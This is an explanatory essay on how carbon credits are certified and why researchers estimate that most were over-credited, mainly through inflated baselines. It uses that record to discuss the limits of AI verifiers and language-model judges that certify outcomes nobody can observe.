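# What carbon offset verification failures predict about AI systems certifying hard-to-observe outcomes

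## What does a carbon credit certify, and which part of it can nobody observe?

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project is said to have kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. The project might protect a forest, hand out stoves that burn less wood, build a wind farm or destroy an industrial waste gas. Companies are now the largest buyers, and they mostly set the credits against their own emissions, which is why people also call them "offsets". Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, count about 3.3 billion credits from the two crediting schemes of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and another 1.9 billion from other programmes.

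A company that buys a carbon credit pays someone else to avoid a tonne of emissions while it goes on emitting its own, so the purchase helps the climate only if the other tonne is really avoided. That depends on what would have happened without the project (the counterfactual), which nobody can measure because it never took place. Auditors and registries have certified credits anyway, and Probst and colleagues estimate that less than 16% of the credits issued to the projects they covered represented real reductions. Machine-learning systems are starting to take over parts of the checking, so the offset record is now also useful as evidence of what goes wrong when someone has to certify an outcome that is hard to observe.

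### From developer to buyer

The developer is the company or group that runs the project and sells its credits. It first chooses a methodology, an approved set of rules for calculating how many credits a type of project earns. The registry approves those rules, reviews the paperwork, and issues and records the credits. One of the largest registries is Verra, an American non-profit whose rules cover projects ranging from forests to metal production. According to Verra's *The VCS Project Lifecycle*, the developer's side also picks the auditor, a third-party firm known as a validation and verification body.

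The developer writes a project description, which the auditor validates. After the registry has registered the project, the developer collects data and writes a monitoring report, which the auditor verifies, though a developer may also put a project through both audits at once. The registry then checks the file and places the credits in the developer's account. Buyers can trade the credits, sometimes through brokers, until somebody retires them. The registry then permanently removes them from circulation so that nobody can use the same tonne twice.

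Verra's *VCS Program Definitions* (2025) distinguishes validation from verification. Validation is an independent judgement on whether a project follows the rules and whether its assumptions about future outcomes are reasonable. Verification happens later and is repeated. Each time, the auditor uses historical data from a monitoring period to judge whether the claimed reductions are materially correct.

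Verification can replace validation's guesses with observations for only half of the comparison. By then the project's emissions are on record, but the emissions of a world without the project still can't be observed. Under the forest rules in Verra's *Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Forest Degradation* (2023), the baseline, which stands in for the counterfactual, is an ex ante estimate (one made before the crediting period), and the same estimate is used in the ex post calculation of what the project achieved. The rules require the baseline to be reassessed from time to time, but the reassessment follows the same procedure with newer data and produces another estimate.

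The registry's own review does not fill the gap. According to Verra's *VCS Program Guide* (2025), staff check that the documents are complete, may check them further for accuracy, and make sure that the auditor has assessed the project properly, but these "reviews do not replace validation or verification". Verra defines its unit as a right to claim one tonne of reduction or removal that an auditor has verified under the programme's rules. Strictly, a credit certifies that an approved firm applied approved rules, though a buyer reads it as a tonne. Whether the tonne is real depends on how accurately the rules estimate reductions and removals.

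### The formula

Leaving aside some deductions, the sum is short:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

Project emissions are those that still occur inside the project, for instance when people cut down trees in a protected forest. Leakage is emissions that the project displaces elsewhere, as when a farmer who can no longer clear land inside the boundary clears land a few kilometres away. Verra has developers count three sources of leakage in forest projects: land clearing that moves elsewhere, timber or fuelwood production that moves because the project has cut supply, and emissions from measures meant to prevent leakage, such as extra fertiliser on existing fields.

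Parts of the leakage term are conventions. Under Verra's *VCS Standard*, a forest developer may assume a 15% deduction at validation for clearing that moves elsewhere and, under some conditions, 10% for market effects. At each verification, the developer has to monitor and calculate leakage, but does not have to count leakage into other countries. This exclusion keeps the calculation workable, but timber markets cross borders, and leaving a tree standing in one country does not reduce emissions if loggers cut another in the next.

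Forest projects face a further deduction for permanence, the requirement that stored carbon stays stored. Because trees can burn and owners can decide not to keep them, the developer puts a share of its credits into a common pool. Nobody may sell these credits, and the registry draws on them when a forest is lost. Verra sets the contribution by multiplying a risk rating by the project's change in stored carbon.

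Additionality is the condition that the reduction would not have happened without revenue from credits. The formula has no separate term for it because it is part of the baseline. If a landowner would have left the forest standing anyway, the true baseline equals the project's emissions and the right number of credits is zero. Nobody can check that directly, so the rules instead test whether a law already requires the activity, whether it would be profitable without credits, and whether some barrier, such as a lack of finance, stands in its way. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026), citing a 2009 study by Lambert Schneider, identifies the last two, investment analysis and barrier analysis, as the most common tests under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism. Both rely heavily on what the developer discloses about its own costs and difficulties.

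Permanence and additionality are both uncertain on the day a registry issues a credit. Anyone with a satellite image can check permanence in thirty years by seeing whether the trees are still there, but nobody can ever observe additionality, because it depends on whether the trees would have been there without the project.

### Three kinds of input

The inputs differ in what it would take to check them. Some are readily observable, some can be observed by a checker with enough money and access, and some can't be observed no matter how much a checker spends. Most project types have inputs of all three kinds.

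| Project | Observable | Observable at a cost | Unobservable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest protection | Hectares cleared inside the project | Carbon stored per hectare, from field plots | Hectares that people would have cleared without the project |
| Efficient stoves | Stoves handed out | Whether each household uses its stove | Wood the household would have burned without it |
| Wind farm | Electricity delivered to the grid | The developer's true costs and financing | Whether the farm would have gone up anyway, and what would have supplied the power |

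Cookstove projects show how inputs that are expensive to check can be misreported. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, sued the founder of one of the world's largest stove developers in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024). The methodology required the number of stoves in place and working. Staff typically visited a small number of households and extrapolated, and at times they found stoves broken or gone. The regulator alleges that staff then rebuilt some of these stoves and reported them as having worked for the whole period, or left the bad results out. If so, they lied about something observable, and a second visit to the same households might have caught it.

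Wind farms have the opposite problem. Their output can be measured very accurately, but their credits also depend on assumptions that a meter can't test. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* quotes Calel and colleagues, who report that most of the Indian wind projects they studied calculated credits by multiplying their output by the average emissions per megawatt-hour of all the plants on the regional grid. This calculation assumes that each unit of wind power replaced one unit of average grid power, and that nobody would have built the wind farm without the credits.

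Leakage is only partly observable. A satellite can count the hectares cleared in a belt of land around a project. Estimating how many of those hectares were cleared because of the project requires another counterfactual, since some would have been cleared anyway.

### A worked example

Suppose a forest project has a baseline loss of 1,000 hectares. Satellite images show that people cleared 300 hectares inside the boundary, and for simplicity there is no leakage, so the developer receives credit for saving 700 hectares. If people would have cleared only 400 hectares without the project, it saved just 100. Its over-crediting ratio, the credits issued divided by the credits that the true effect would justify, is then 7. At an illustrative 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, the registry has issued 350,000 credits instead of 50,000.

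The satellite made no mistake in this example, so a better one would not change the result. If the observed loss were off by 10%, or 30 hectares, the credit of 700 hectares would change by about 4%. A 10% error in the baseline, or 100 hectares, would change it by about 14%. In general, with baseline loss B and observed loss P, a small percentage error in the baseline changes the credit by B/(B − P) times that percentage, while the same percentage error in the observed loss changes it by P/(B − P) times. The baseline error always has the larger effect because any project that earns credits has a baseline above its observed loss.

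An error in the baseline has the largest proportional effect on projects that claim small reductions. If the observed loss were 900 hectares instead of 300, the developer would earn credit for 100 hectares, and the same 10% error in the baseline would either double that credit or reduce it to zero.

There is also a limit to how much bad measurement can inflate credits. If a project's correct baseline is 400 hectares of forest loss and it really saves 100, a developer who hides all the remaining clearing reports zero loss and collects credit for 400 hectares, four times the real saving. An honest measurement against the wrong baseline can do more damage than this fraud, because the baseline can be overstated up to the size of the forest.

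Leakage quickly raises the ratio of credited to real savings, because the same area is subtracted from both the large claimed saving and the small real one. If the project pushes 50 hectares of clearing outside its boundary and the developer deducts them correctly, the credit falls from 700 hectares to 650 and the real saving from 100 to 50, so the ratio rises from 7 to 13.

Rule-makers know that baselines tend to be too high, and one remedy is to lower them. *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, a standard from the United Nations climate body (UNFCCC) in effect since May 2025, requires the crediting baseline to be below a conservative estimate of business as usual. This should help where the estimate is roughly right. In the example, a 10% cut would lower the baseline to 900 hectares and the over-crediting ratio from 7 to 6.

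### What an AI verifier could do

An AI verifier is a machine-learning system whose output decides, or strongly influences, whether a claimed outcome gets certified. It could do four jobs in a carbon market, and people can check some of them much more fully than others.

An AI system could label each patch of a satellite image as forest or cleared land. This task concerns the 300 hectares in the example. People can check the labels by visiting the site or buying sharper images. Registries already do some of this monitoring remotely, and Verra has a system for detecting losses in credited forests.

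An AI system could check data such as readings from electricity meters or temperature sensors on stoves, and flag gaps, copied values or patterns that look invented. This would make some expensive checks cheaper. But a sensor on a new stove can't show whether the household is still using its old fire as well.

A language-model judge (a language model that scores or approves texts) could compare project descriptions and monitoring reports with the methodology, which is close to what auditors and registry staff do now. But a file can be complete, consistent and compliant with the rules even when its baseline is wrong by a factor of two and a half, as in the example.

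The remaining job is to estimate the counterfactual. Verra's newer forest rules already use a model for this, though not necessarily a machine-learning one. *VM0048 after two years*, by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, explains that outside data providers map the risk of deforestation across a whole jurisdiction and assign each project a share of the expected loss. In *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD*, the firm says that risk depends on a forest's distance from past clearing, so a project deep in the interior gets little or no baseline. It calls the method a major improvement because the baselines of separate projects can no longer add up to more than the jurisdiction's total, but points out that nobody estimates the allocation model's uncertainty or carries it into the credits. Developers must report a 90% confidence interval for sampling error on their hectares, yet the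 allocation is the less certain part of the calculation.

Builders can test such a model on land without projects, or on past years, by comparing its predictions with the clearing that followed. But developers choose where to start projects, and they may know that a road is not coming or that an owner never meant to sell. A model that predicts well for the average forest can then be wrong for the forests whose developers apply.

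All four jobs depend on proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the outcome people care about. Verra sensibly accepts a proxy only where it correlates strongly with what it replaces, but a correlation that held while nobody had a reason to disturb it may fail once money depends on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure used as a target stops measuring well.

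In California's forest programme, for example, landowners could earn credits at the outset if their forest held more carbon than a regional average. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets*, found that the Southern Cascades average combined a wet, carbon-rich western area with two drier ones, and that almost all the projects were in the western area. The average was a fine description of the region, but using it to set payments rewarded people for owning trees that were already there. This required no false measurements, and Badgley and colleagues say their findings do not depend on whether anyone meant to exploit the rule.

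Buyers in other markets also pay for results without being able to observe what would have happened otherwise. Some electricity grid operators pay customers to use less power at peak times. A meter records actual use, but the payment also depends on the customer's normal use, which the operator has to estimate. A factory that had already planned to shut that afternoon gets paid for a reduction it would have made without the payment. Governments sometimes pay job-training firms by the number of trainees who find work, without knowing how many would have found it anyway. Health programmes that earn money for each hospital admission they prevent raise the same problem.

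The funder of a training scheme can admit applicants by lottery and compare those who got in with those who did not. This gives a fair estimate of the average effect, though not of the effect on any one person. Carbon projects rarely allow such a comparison. Of the 65 studies that Probst and colleagues gathered, only nine were randomised trials. Most of those were about stoves, and one was about forests.

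## How far did issued credits exceed real reductions, and how is that known?

Without a lottery to decide which land gets a forest project, researchers have to find land that had no project but faced similar pressures, and compare how much forest each lost after the project began. By these quasi-experimental estimates, forest projects earned several times more credits than they should have, and most other project types that researchers have examined were over-credited by even more.

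### Two ways to build a comparison

Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, sampled 0.09-hectare satellite pixels inside each project and looked for a matching pixel outside the project for each one. A match had to be in the same country and ecoregion (an area with similar plants and animals) and 5 to 2,000 km from the project. It also needed the same land cover as the project pixel when the project started, and five and ten years before that.

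Among the candidates that passed, they took the pixel closest to the project pixel in elevation, slope, travel time to a health clinic (a stand-in for access to markets), and the share of intact and cleared forest within a kilometre. They then checked whether the two groups really were alike by calculating, for each characteristic,

standardised difference = (control mean − project mean) / typical spread

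and threw out any set of pairs in which a difference was larger than 0.25 in either direction. They repeated the procedure 100 times with different samples. The satellite record shows how much intact forest each group went on to lose, and the gap between them, scaled up to the size of the project, is the estimated saving.

Matching assumes that two pixels that are alike on everything the researchers measured don't differ in any other way that affects clearing. This assumption can fail because developers may know things about a plot that no map shows.

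Synthetic control treats the project as a single unit and compares it with a weighted mix of other areas, called donors. Suppose a site lost 15 hectares of forest a year before its project began, while one donor lost 10 and another lost 30. A mix weighted three quarters to the first donor and one quarter to the second also lost 15. After the project starts, the first donor loses 12 hectares a year and the second loses 40, so the mix loses 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 40 = 19. If the project site loses 13, the estimated saving is 6 hectares a year. A developer whose baseline predicted a loss of 40 hectares a year without the project would have claimed a saving of 27.

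West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, used this method on 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. For each project, they placed 1,000 circles at random, each the size of the project, as possible comparison areas. They kept the circles whose surrounding 10 km had lost forest at nearly the same rate as the project's surroundings. They then used software to find the weighted combination of these circles that best matched the project's characteristics and its record of clearing since 2001.

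To test the mixes, they first built one using only the first half of the years before the project and checked whether it predicted the second half. They then ran a placebo test, repeating the whole procedure on donor areas, which had no project and therefore a true effect of zero. The gaps in those areas show how large a difference can arise by chance. A project's saving counts as statistically significant only if it is unusually large compared with those gaps.

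This method assumes that a mix of areas whose clearing followed the project area's in the past would have kept following it without the project. Unmeasured differences between the areas bias the estimate less than in matching, as long as they already affected past clearing. But if a forest has lost almost no trees, the software has little basis for choosing a mix, because many mixes fit a flat line.

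Both methods have an advantage over an ex ante baseline because they use what actually happened to comparable land during the project. If beef prices fall or a government starts to enforce its forest laws, clearing should also drop on the comparison land, so the project gets no credit for that decline.

### The range across project types

Outside forestry, researchers have to find other comparisons. Probst and colleagues, whose overall estimate of less than 16% opened the previous section, combined 14 studies of 2,346 crediting projects. For each project type, Probst and colleagues divided the reductions that projects probably achieved by the credits they received, which is the over-crediting ratio turned upside down, and gave more weight to projects with more credits. They applied the results to 972 million credits and concluded that 812 million of them probably did not represent real reductions.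 (Strictly, that leaves slightly more than 16%, but the mismatch is too small to matter.)

| Project type | Share of credits that were real | What researchers compared the projects with |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | No significant effect | Wind farms that went up without credits |
| Improved forest management in the US | No significant effect | Similar forests outside the programme |
| Efficient stoves | 11% | Households without the new stove; published figures on stove and fuel use |
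| SF6 destruction | 16% | Mainly the same plants' waste gas when making more of it earned no extra credits |
| Forest protection | 25% | Matched land or synthetic controls |
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | The same plants' waste gas when making more of it earned no extra credits |

SF6 and HFC-23 are powerful industrial greenhouse gases. A factory usually has no reason to destroy them unless a law requires it or somebody pays, so most of this destruction probably would not have happened without credits. Credits still exceeded real reductions because some plants produced more waste gas when they could earn credits for destroying it. Wind farms are at the low end for real reductions because they earn most of their money from selling electricity, and the little extra from credits rarely decides whether anyone builds them. Improved forest management means changing how owners log a forest so that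 it holds more carbon.

Some rows rest on stronger evidence than others. The wind figure comes from one study, which found no significant evidence that the 1,494 Chinese wind farms with credits were less financially viable than those without. The figures for the two industrial gases come from five plants in total. The stove figure comes mostly from a recalculation of 51 projects. A randomised trial of one other project, in India, gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households and found no significant change in their firewood use. Of the households with a new stove, 40% also kept using the old one.

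Probst and colleagues also scored "no significant effect" as zero, which is harsher than the evidence allows. One of their sources, a study of 90 American forest projects, found that timber investment funds cut fewer trees after joining while other owners cut more, and that the two roughly cancelled out, which could still leave a small real benefit.

But most of what the studies left out would increase the estimated excess of credits over real reductions. The stove recalculation did not test additionality. The forest studies accepted the developers' figures for how much carbon a hectare holds, although a separate check of 12 projects found those figures 23% to 30% higher than those in the scientific literature. The estimate also makes no allowance for trees that later burn or for two projects that claim the same tonne.

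### Why forest projects have two over-crediting ratios

Swinfield and colleagues brought together six quasi-experimental evaluations of 44 forest protection (REDD+) projects, which were 45% of the REDD+ projects producing credits by 2020. The average estimate for 36 of the 44 projects was a reduction in deforestation. The reduction was statistically significant in 12 of the 42 projects for which they could calculate a margin of error. Eight projects lost more forest than their comparison land, but the difference was significant for only one of them.

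If the projects had done nothing, about half would have shown reductions by chance, so 36 out of 44 is decent evidence that many of them worked. But they worked much less well than their credits implied. The mean over-crediting ratio was 4.1 (95% interval 2.7 to 7.0), and the aggregate ratio for all the projects was 10.7 (interval 5.4 to 26.5).

Two things drive these numbers apart, and an invented example with four projects shows both:

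| Project | Hectares credited | Hectares really saved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| B | 300 | 100 | 3 |
| C | 4,000 | 400 | 10 |
| D | 600 | −50 | undefined |

The mean ratio gives equal weight to each project it includes. It must exclude project D, because a ratio makes no sense for a project that did worse than its comparison land, so the mean is (2 + 3 + 10) / 3 = 5. The aggregate ratio divides total credits by total savings. For A, B and C alone it is 4,400 / 550 = 8, because the large project C gets more weight. Adding D raises the credits to 5,000 and lowers the savings to 500, for a ratio of 10.

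The same happened with the real projects. When Swinfield and colleagues left out the nine largest issuers, the ratio for the rest fell to about 4.0. The mean better describes a typical project, though it omits projects with no estimated benefit. The aggregate matters for the atmosphere and for a buyer who picks credits at random, since most credits come from the big issuers. But two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru saved more forest than they claimed.

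The very large projects also make the interval around 10.7 wide. Swinfield and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly drawing projects at random from their sample, and the ratio varies a good deal depending on how many of the very large ones a draw includes. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that all the comparisons are biased in the same direction.

### The fight over the 2023 study

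The most contested of the six evaluations is the one by West and colleagues. They found good comparisons for 26 sites, of which only six showed evidence of reduced deforestation, four of them in Peru. For the 18 projects with enough public data, developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, and West and colleagues estimated that 5.5 million, or 6.2%, would represent additional reductions. Those figures come from a preprint. The peer-reviewed version, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, later published in *Science*, also found that most of the sites had not significantly reduced deforestation.

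Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) replied in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* that the paper should be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a company that maps forests from satellite data, and one belonged to an advisory group at Verra, the registry that had certified the projects. These ties are a reason to read their objections carefully, but some of the objections are good.

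Mitchard and colleagues' criticisms of the study by West and colleagues include two arithmetic errors. West and colleagues compared their estimate with the 89 million credits that developers had predicted, rather than the roughly 65 million the projects had received. They also included clearing from before the projects began in the baseline totals, which lowered the carbon dioxide saved per hectare from 268 tonnes to 207. Mitchard and colleagues calculate that fixing both errors raises the share of credits backed by real reductions from the published 6.1% to 9.8%.

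A potentially much larger correction concerns the satellite map. Suppose a map detects a share *d* of true clearing and wrongly marks a share *f* of standing forest as cleared. If these error rates are the same inside and outside the project, then

measured saving = true saving × (d − f)

With the map makers' rates for wet tropical forest (83% and 0.2%), the measured saving is 17% too small. With the rates from a study of drier parts of Africa (19% and 8%), it is 89% too small.

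Dividing the corrected 9.8% by 0.83 gives about 12%, which changes little, but dividing it by 0.11 gives almost 90%, which would eliminate most of the apparent over-crediting. The second set of rates can't apply to the whole sample, though, because the projects that showed savings were in Peru, Colombia and Cambodia. The objection does make it plausible that some African projects had real effects that the map was too poor to show.

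Mitchard and colleagues also criticized the choice of donors. One Congolese project was in dense rainforest, entirely within a logging concession, but three of its four donors were in savanna woodland and none was in a concession. The validation test was also lax. Any mix of donors passed if its error was less than 0.5% of the project's area, although ten of the sites had lost less than that in total before their projects began. Under two stricter tests, 24 of 30 sites failed. When they dropped the filter for clearing in the surrounding 10 km, the result changed sign for seven sites. The estimate for one Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares saved to 2,500 hectares lost.

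This is serious criticism of the estimates for individual projects, but it is less clear that it shows the credits were valid. Calyx Global's *The REDD controversy* (2024) agreed that some of the complaints about the controls seemed valid but considered it immaterial whether 6% or 10% of the credits were real. It also noted that the rebuttal neither defended the developers' baselines nor proposed alternatives.

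The firm examined a Tanzanian project that Mitchard and colleagues had used as an example of a bad control. The synthetic control was a poor match, losing about 18 hectares a year while the project area lost about 7. But the developer's baseline rose from 21 hectares in 2017 to 547 in 2020. Even if the satellite had missed four fifths of the clearing in the project area, so that the true rate was 35 hectares a year, the 2020 baseline was more than 15 times too high unless pressure on the forest had risen suddenly and sharply.

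Two years later, West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025) published an opinion article, *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*, that concedes some points about method. They accept that results can depend on methodological choices, call robustness checks essential, and say that no single ex post method should count as definitive. They don't answer the rebuttal's charges one by one, and they still hold that the evidence shows exaggerated claims.

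The 2026 synthesis settles much of this. Mitchard and colleagues had suggested that matching pixels might suit deforestation better than synthetic control, but evaluations that matched pixels also found over-crediting. Probst and colleagues calculated from the most favourable study they used, a pixel-matching study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, that only 42% of credits were real. Swinfield and colleagues also compared one widely used public map with the developers' own maps inside 36 projects, and the public map did not detect less clearing. West and colleagues had used a different map, so the comparison doesn't test theirs directly, but it does show that over-crediting remains when researchers use a map without the alleged fault.

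The two studies found similar shares of projects with a statistically significant reduction in deforestation, 23% in the first and 29% in the second, but they summarize their results differently. The first reports that most sites achieved no significant reduction, while the second, a synthesis, reports that most projects reduced deforestation. The synthesis could combine several estimates for most projects, which could reveal a pattern in small effects that would have looked like noise in a single study. Julia Jones, a co-author of the synthesis, says that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'" in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*.

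### Errors the studies could share

Agreement among six evaluations is weaker evidence if they all share the same error, such as an unmeasured confounder that affects both where developers put projects and how much forest would have been lost without them. Land value is an obvious candidate. Swinfield and colleagues' only proxy for it was travel time to a clinic in 2019, and a town with a clinic may not have a sawmill. Most of the projects also started before 2019 and may themselves have affected how people travel.

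This bias could lead the studies to overestimate or underestimate a project's real reductions. If developers prefer forests that, for reasons a map doesn't show, nobody was going to clear, then the matched land was at greater risk than the project land. The studies then overestimate the reductions, and the true over-crediting is worse than they report. The studies underestimate the reductions if developers choose forests they know will soon be threatened, such as by a logging concession about to open. According to Mitchard and colleagues, this was the case for the Congolese project.

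Such a factor would need several times the influence of the strongest measured factor to undermine the evidence of over-crediting, according to an analysis by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues that Swinfield and colleagues cite. West and colleagues compared working projects with places that were going to become projects later. Developers had picked both, so whatever attracts developers should be present in both groups. West and colleagues found no significant effect on deforestation in any version of this test, though the sample was small.

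Leakage can also distort the comparison. Take the forest from the previous section, which would have lost 400 hectares without its project and lost 300 with it. If 50 hectares of the clearing moved into the control land, that land would lose 450 hectares, and the study would report a saving of 150 hectares when the true net saving was 50. Swinfield and colleagues left out control land within 5 km of any project for this reason, but a timber company could still move its clearing to control land in another province.

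Developers probably deduct too little for leakage. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues report that 75 forest projects deducted on average 2.6% for activities that moved and 4.4% for effects on markets. A review of leakage in the forest sector found an average of 39.6%, with individual estimates from −10% to 100%. Nobody knows the right deduction for a given project. Leakage also matters for the credits themselves, since the forest evaluations compare clearing and mostly don't subtract what a project displaced.

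Verra objected that West and colleagues had studied 24 of its 93 registered forest projects and could not generalise to the rest, which was a fair point in 2023. Since then, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, have evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries. According to Eos, a science news magazine, they found evidence of forest preservation behind only 13.2% of the credits.

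None of these samples is random, because researchers can evaluate only projects that publish usable boundaries and figures. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Developers with poor projects have little reason to publish good data, but a corrupted map file may just be the result of carelessness. Coverage of other project types is less complete. Probst and colleagues found no study of waste management or industrial manufacturing projects that met their standards, and the credits they analysed make up 19% of those issued. All the forest results concern the first generation of projects, under rules that registries are now replacing.

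### What agreement between estimates is worth

Both the independent figures and the baselines they are used to criticise are estimates of a counterfactual, so a developer could fairly ask why anyone should prefer one to the other.

Researchers can check their methods by testing them where the truth is known, as in the placebo tests. Swinfield and colleagues also cite work on simulated landscapes, where researchers set the deforestation rates themselves and found that methods of this kind recovered them reliably. These tests don't prove that a method works for a real forest with a self-interested developer, but they rule out many possible errors.

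The six evaluations also rely on different assumptions, since they use three different forest maps and include both matching and synthetic control. An error in one map should not reappear in another, and a factor that biases a pixel match may already be reflected in the deforestation history used to build a synthetic control. For the aggregate ratio to fall from 10.7 to 1, the projects must have saved nearly eleven times as much forest as the evaluations found on average, which would require large errors in the same direction in nearly all the evaluations.

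The six evaluations are not fully independent, though. Two came from West's group and three from overlapping teams around Cambridge, and several of these researchers also co-wrote the synthesis. Two of its authors also founded an initiative to bring scientific methods into credit markets. The evaluation by Tang and colleagues should count for more than a sixth of the evidence, because a separate team reached a similar answer.

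The agreement is much weaker for single projects. Probst and colleagues compared the results of West's group and Guizar-Coutiño's for the same 26 projects. The overall estimates were fairly close, at 10.5% and 18.5% of credits real, but the correlation between the project-by-project figures was only 0.4, so one group's results account for about a sixth of the variation in the other's (0.4² = 0.16). We can therefore conclude that the market as a whole issued several times too many credits, but usually not whether a particular project should have received 100,000 or 200,000. If an AI verifier is trained or tested on these estimates, the "correct" answer for each project will depend heavily on which research group supplied it.

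## Did the excess come from poor measurement or from inflated baselines?

A forest project can receive too many credits because someone undercounted the deforestation inside it or because its baseline was too high. In the projects where researchers have been able to separate the two causes, nearly all the excess came from the baseline.

Baselines became too high in several ways, most of which didn't require anyone to lie. Developers could choose between permitted calculations that gave very different results. Landowners and companies whose baselines happened to be too high had the most reason to join. Some chemical plants produced more waste gas to earn credits for destroying it.

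### Replacing one input at a time

Swinfield and colleagues had the necessary data for 17 forest projects. They started with their own estimate of the deforestation each project had avoided, then replaced their inputs with the developer's one at a time until they reached the figure on which the credits were based. The table gives the median across the projects at each stage, as a percentage of the forest per year.

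| Input replaced | Avoided deforestation | Change | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (matched control land, public satellite map) | 0.18 | | |
| Clearing inside the project, now from the developer's own map | 0.20 | +0.02 | about +2% |
| Control land, now the developer's reference area | 0.64 | +0.44 | +57% |
| Clearing in the reference area, now adjusted to what the developer's map would probably have detected | 0.35 | −0.29 | −38% |
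| Reference area's past clearing, now the developer's certified baseline | 0.95 | +0.60 | +78% |

The gap to explain is 0.95 − 0.18 = 0.77 percentage points, and each share is the change at that stage divided by 0.77. For the reference areas, for instance, it is 0.44 / 0.77 = 57%. (Rounding in the medians can move the shares by about a point.)

Measurement error inside the projects explains little of the excess. In the 36-project comparison from the previous section, the developers' maps showed less clearing than the public map (medians of 0.17% and 0.26% a year). But the difference was no longer significant when Swinfield and colleagues included degraded forest and counted only clearing that lasted more than two and a half years. The developers' maps may have missed short-lived damage, since they typically compare two dates while the public map tracks every disturbance in between.

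The negative share comes from assuming that developers' maps missed as much clearing in the reference areas as they did inside the projects. Swinfield and colleagues made this assumption because developers rarely report how much clearing their own maps found in the reference area. Inside the projects, the median ratio of clearing on the developers' maps to clearing on the public map was 0.58, so they multiplied the public map's figure for the reference areas by this ratio. If the assumption is right, the developers' maps made the baselines lower than the public map would have, so differences in mapping hid some of the over-crediting.

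The last share is what remains after the other steps. Swinfield and colleagues attribute it to the ex ante models that forecast clearing in the project from past clearing in the reference area, but it also includes any error in the earlier steps. Without the adjustment for the developers' maps, the remainder would be 0.95 − 0.64 = 0.31 points, or 40% of the gap instead of 78%.

The order of the steps also affects how much each one contributes to the gap. Suppose a hypothetical project loses 0.07% of its forest a year on the public map and 0.05% on the developer's. Its control land loses 0.25%, its reference area loses 0.69%, and its certified baseline is 1.00%. These numbers reproduce every median in the table. Applying the factor of 0.58 before switching to the reference area reduces the control land's loss to 0.145%, which lowers the avoided deforestation by 14% of the gap. Switching to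 the reference area's adjusted loss of 0.40% then adds 33% of the gap instead of 57%.

Seventeen projects is also a small sample. The overall difference between 0.18 and 0.95 was statistically significant, but most of the individual steps were not. Swinfield and colleagues also measured clearing in the reference areas in the years before each project, but in the control land during it. If deforestation was falling across a country, some of the 57% reflects that decline rather than the choice of land.

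The split between reference areas and modelling is therefore very uncertain, but both are parts of the baseline. Together with the mapping adjustment, they account for 0.75 of the 0.77 points.

### Choosing among permitted baselines

Developers chose their own reference areas, within limits. Two of the four methodologies in use generally required the reference area's characteristics to fall within 10% of the project's range, another allowed 20% or 30%, and the fourth set no numerical limit.

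The reference areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest. The median standardised difference was 0.30 for travel time and 0.42 for forest cover, both above the 0.25 limit that Swinfield and colleagues set for matched land. One project in Peru was next to its reference area, yet the average travel time to a clinic was 25.5 hours from the project and 13.8 hours from the reference area. Land that is easier to reach usually loses more forest. The median reference area lost 0.69% a year, compared with 0.41% for the control land, but with so few projects the difference could be due to chance.

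Verra had made the opposite complaint about the earlier studies by West's group, that they compared projects with land probably under no serious threat. That complaint is harder to make about the 17-project analysis, because its matched land was nearly identical to the projects on every characteristic measured. It could still be true if the projects faced some threat that those characteristics don't capture.

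The choice of calculation gave developers even more discretion. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) studied four projects that had each used a different methodology. In *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, they calculated seven alternative baselines for each project by applying all four methodologies with different permitted options.

| Project | Lowest alternative (hectares) | Highest alternative (hectares) | Official baseline (hectares) | Highest / lowest |
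|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 363 | 8,713 | 4,547 | 24 |
| Peru | 3,092 | 77,943 | 26,528 | 25 |
| DR Congo | 11,271 | 60,512 | 66,896 | 5 |
| Colombia | 931 | 3,166 | 8,735 | 3 |

The highest alternative baseline was on average more than 14 times the lowest. Some of that spread comes from how two of the methodologies allocate forecast clearing. The developer forecasts clearing for a whole region, uses software to map which patches are most at risk, and assigns the clearing to the riskiest patches first. Only clearing assigned inside the project counts towards its baseline, so a small change in the map can move thousands of hectares of clearing into or out of the project.

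West and colleagues tried two common algorithms for this map. Under one of the methodologies, a neural network gave the Brazilian project a baseline of 8,713 hectares for its first five years, while the other algorithm gave 320. In Peru the neural network produced the lower figure, 2,843 hectares against 11,853. Neither algorithm always gives the higher baseline, so a developer who runs both and keeps the higher result can get a higher baseline than one who commits to either in advance.

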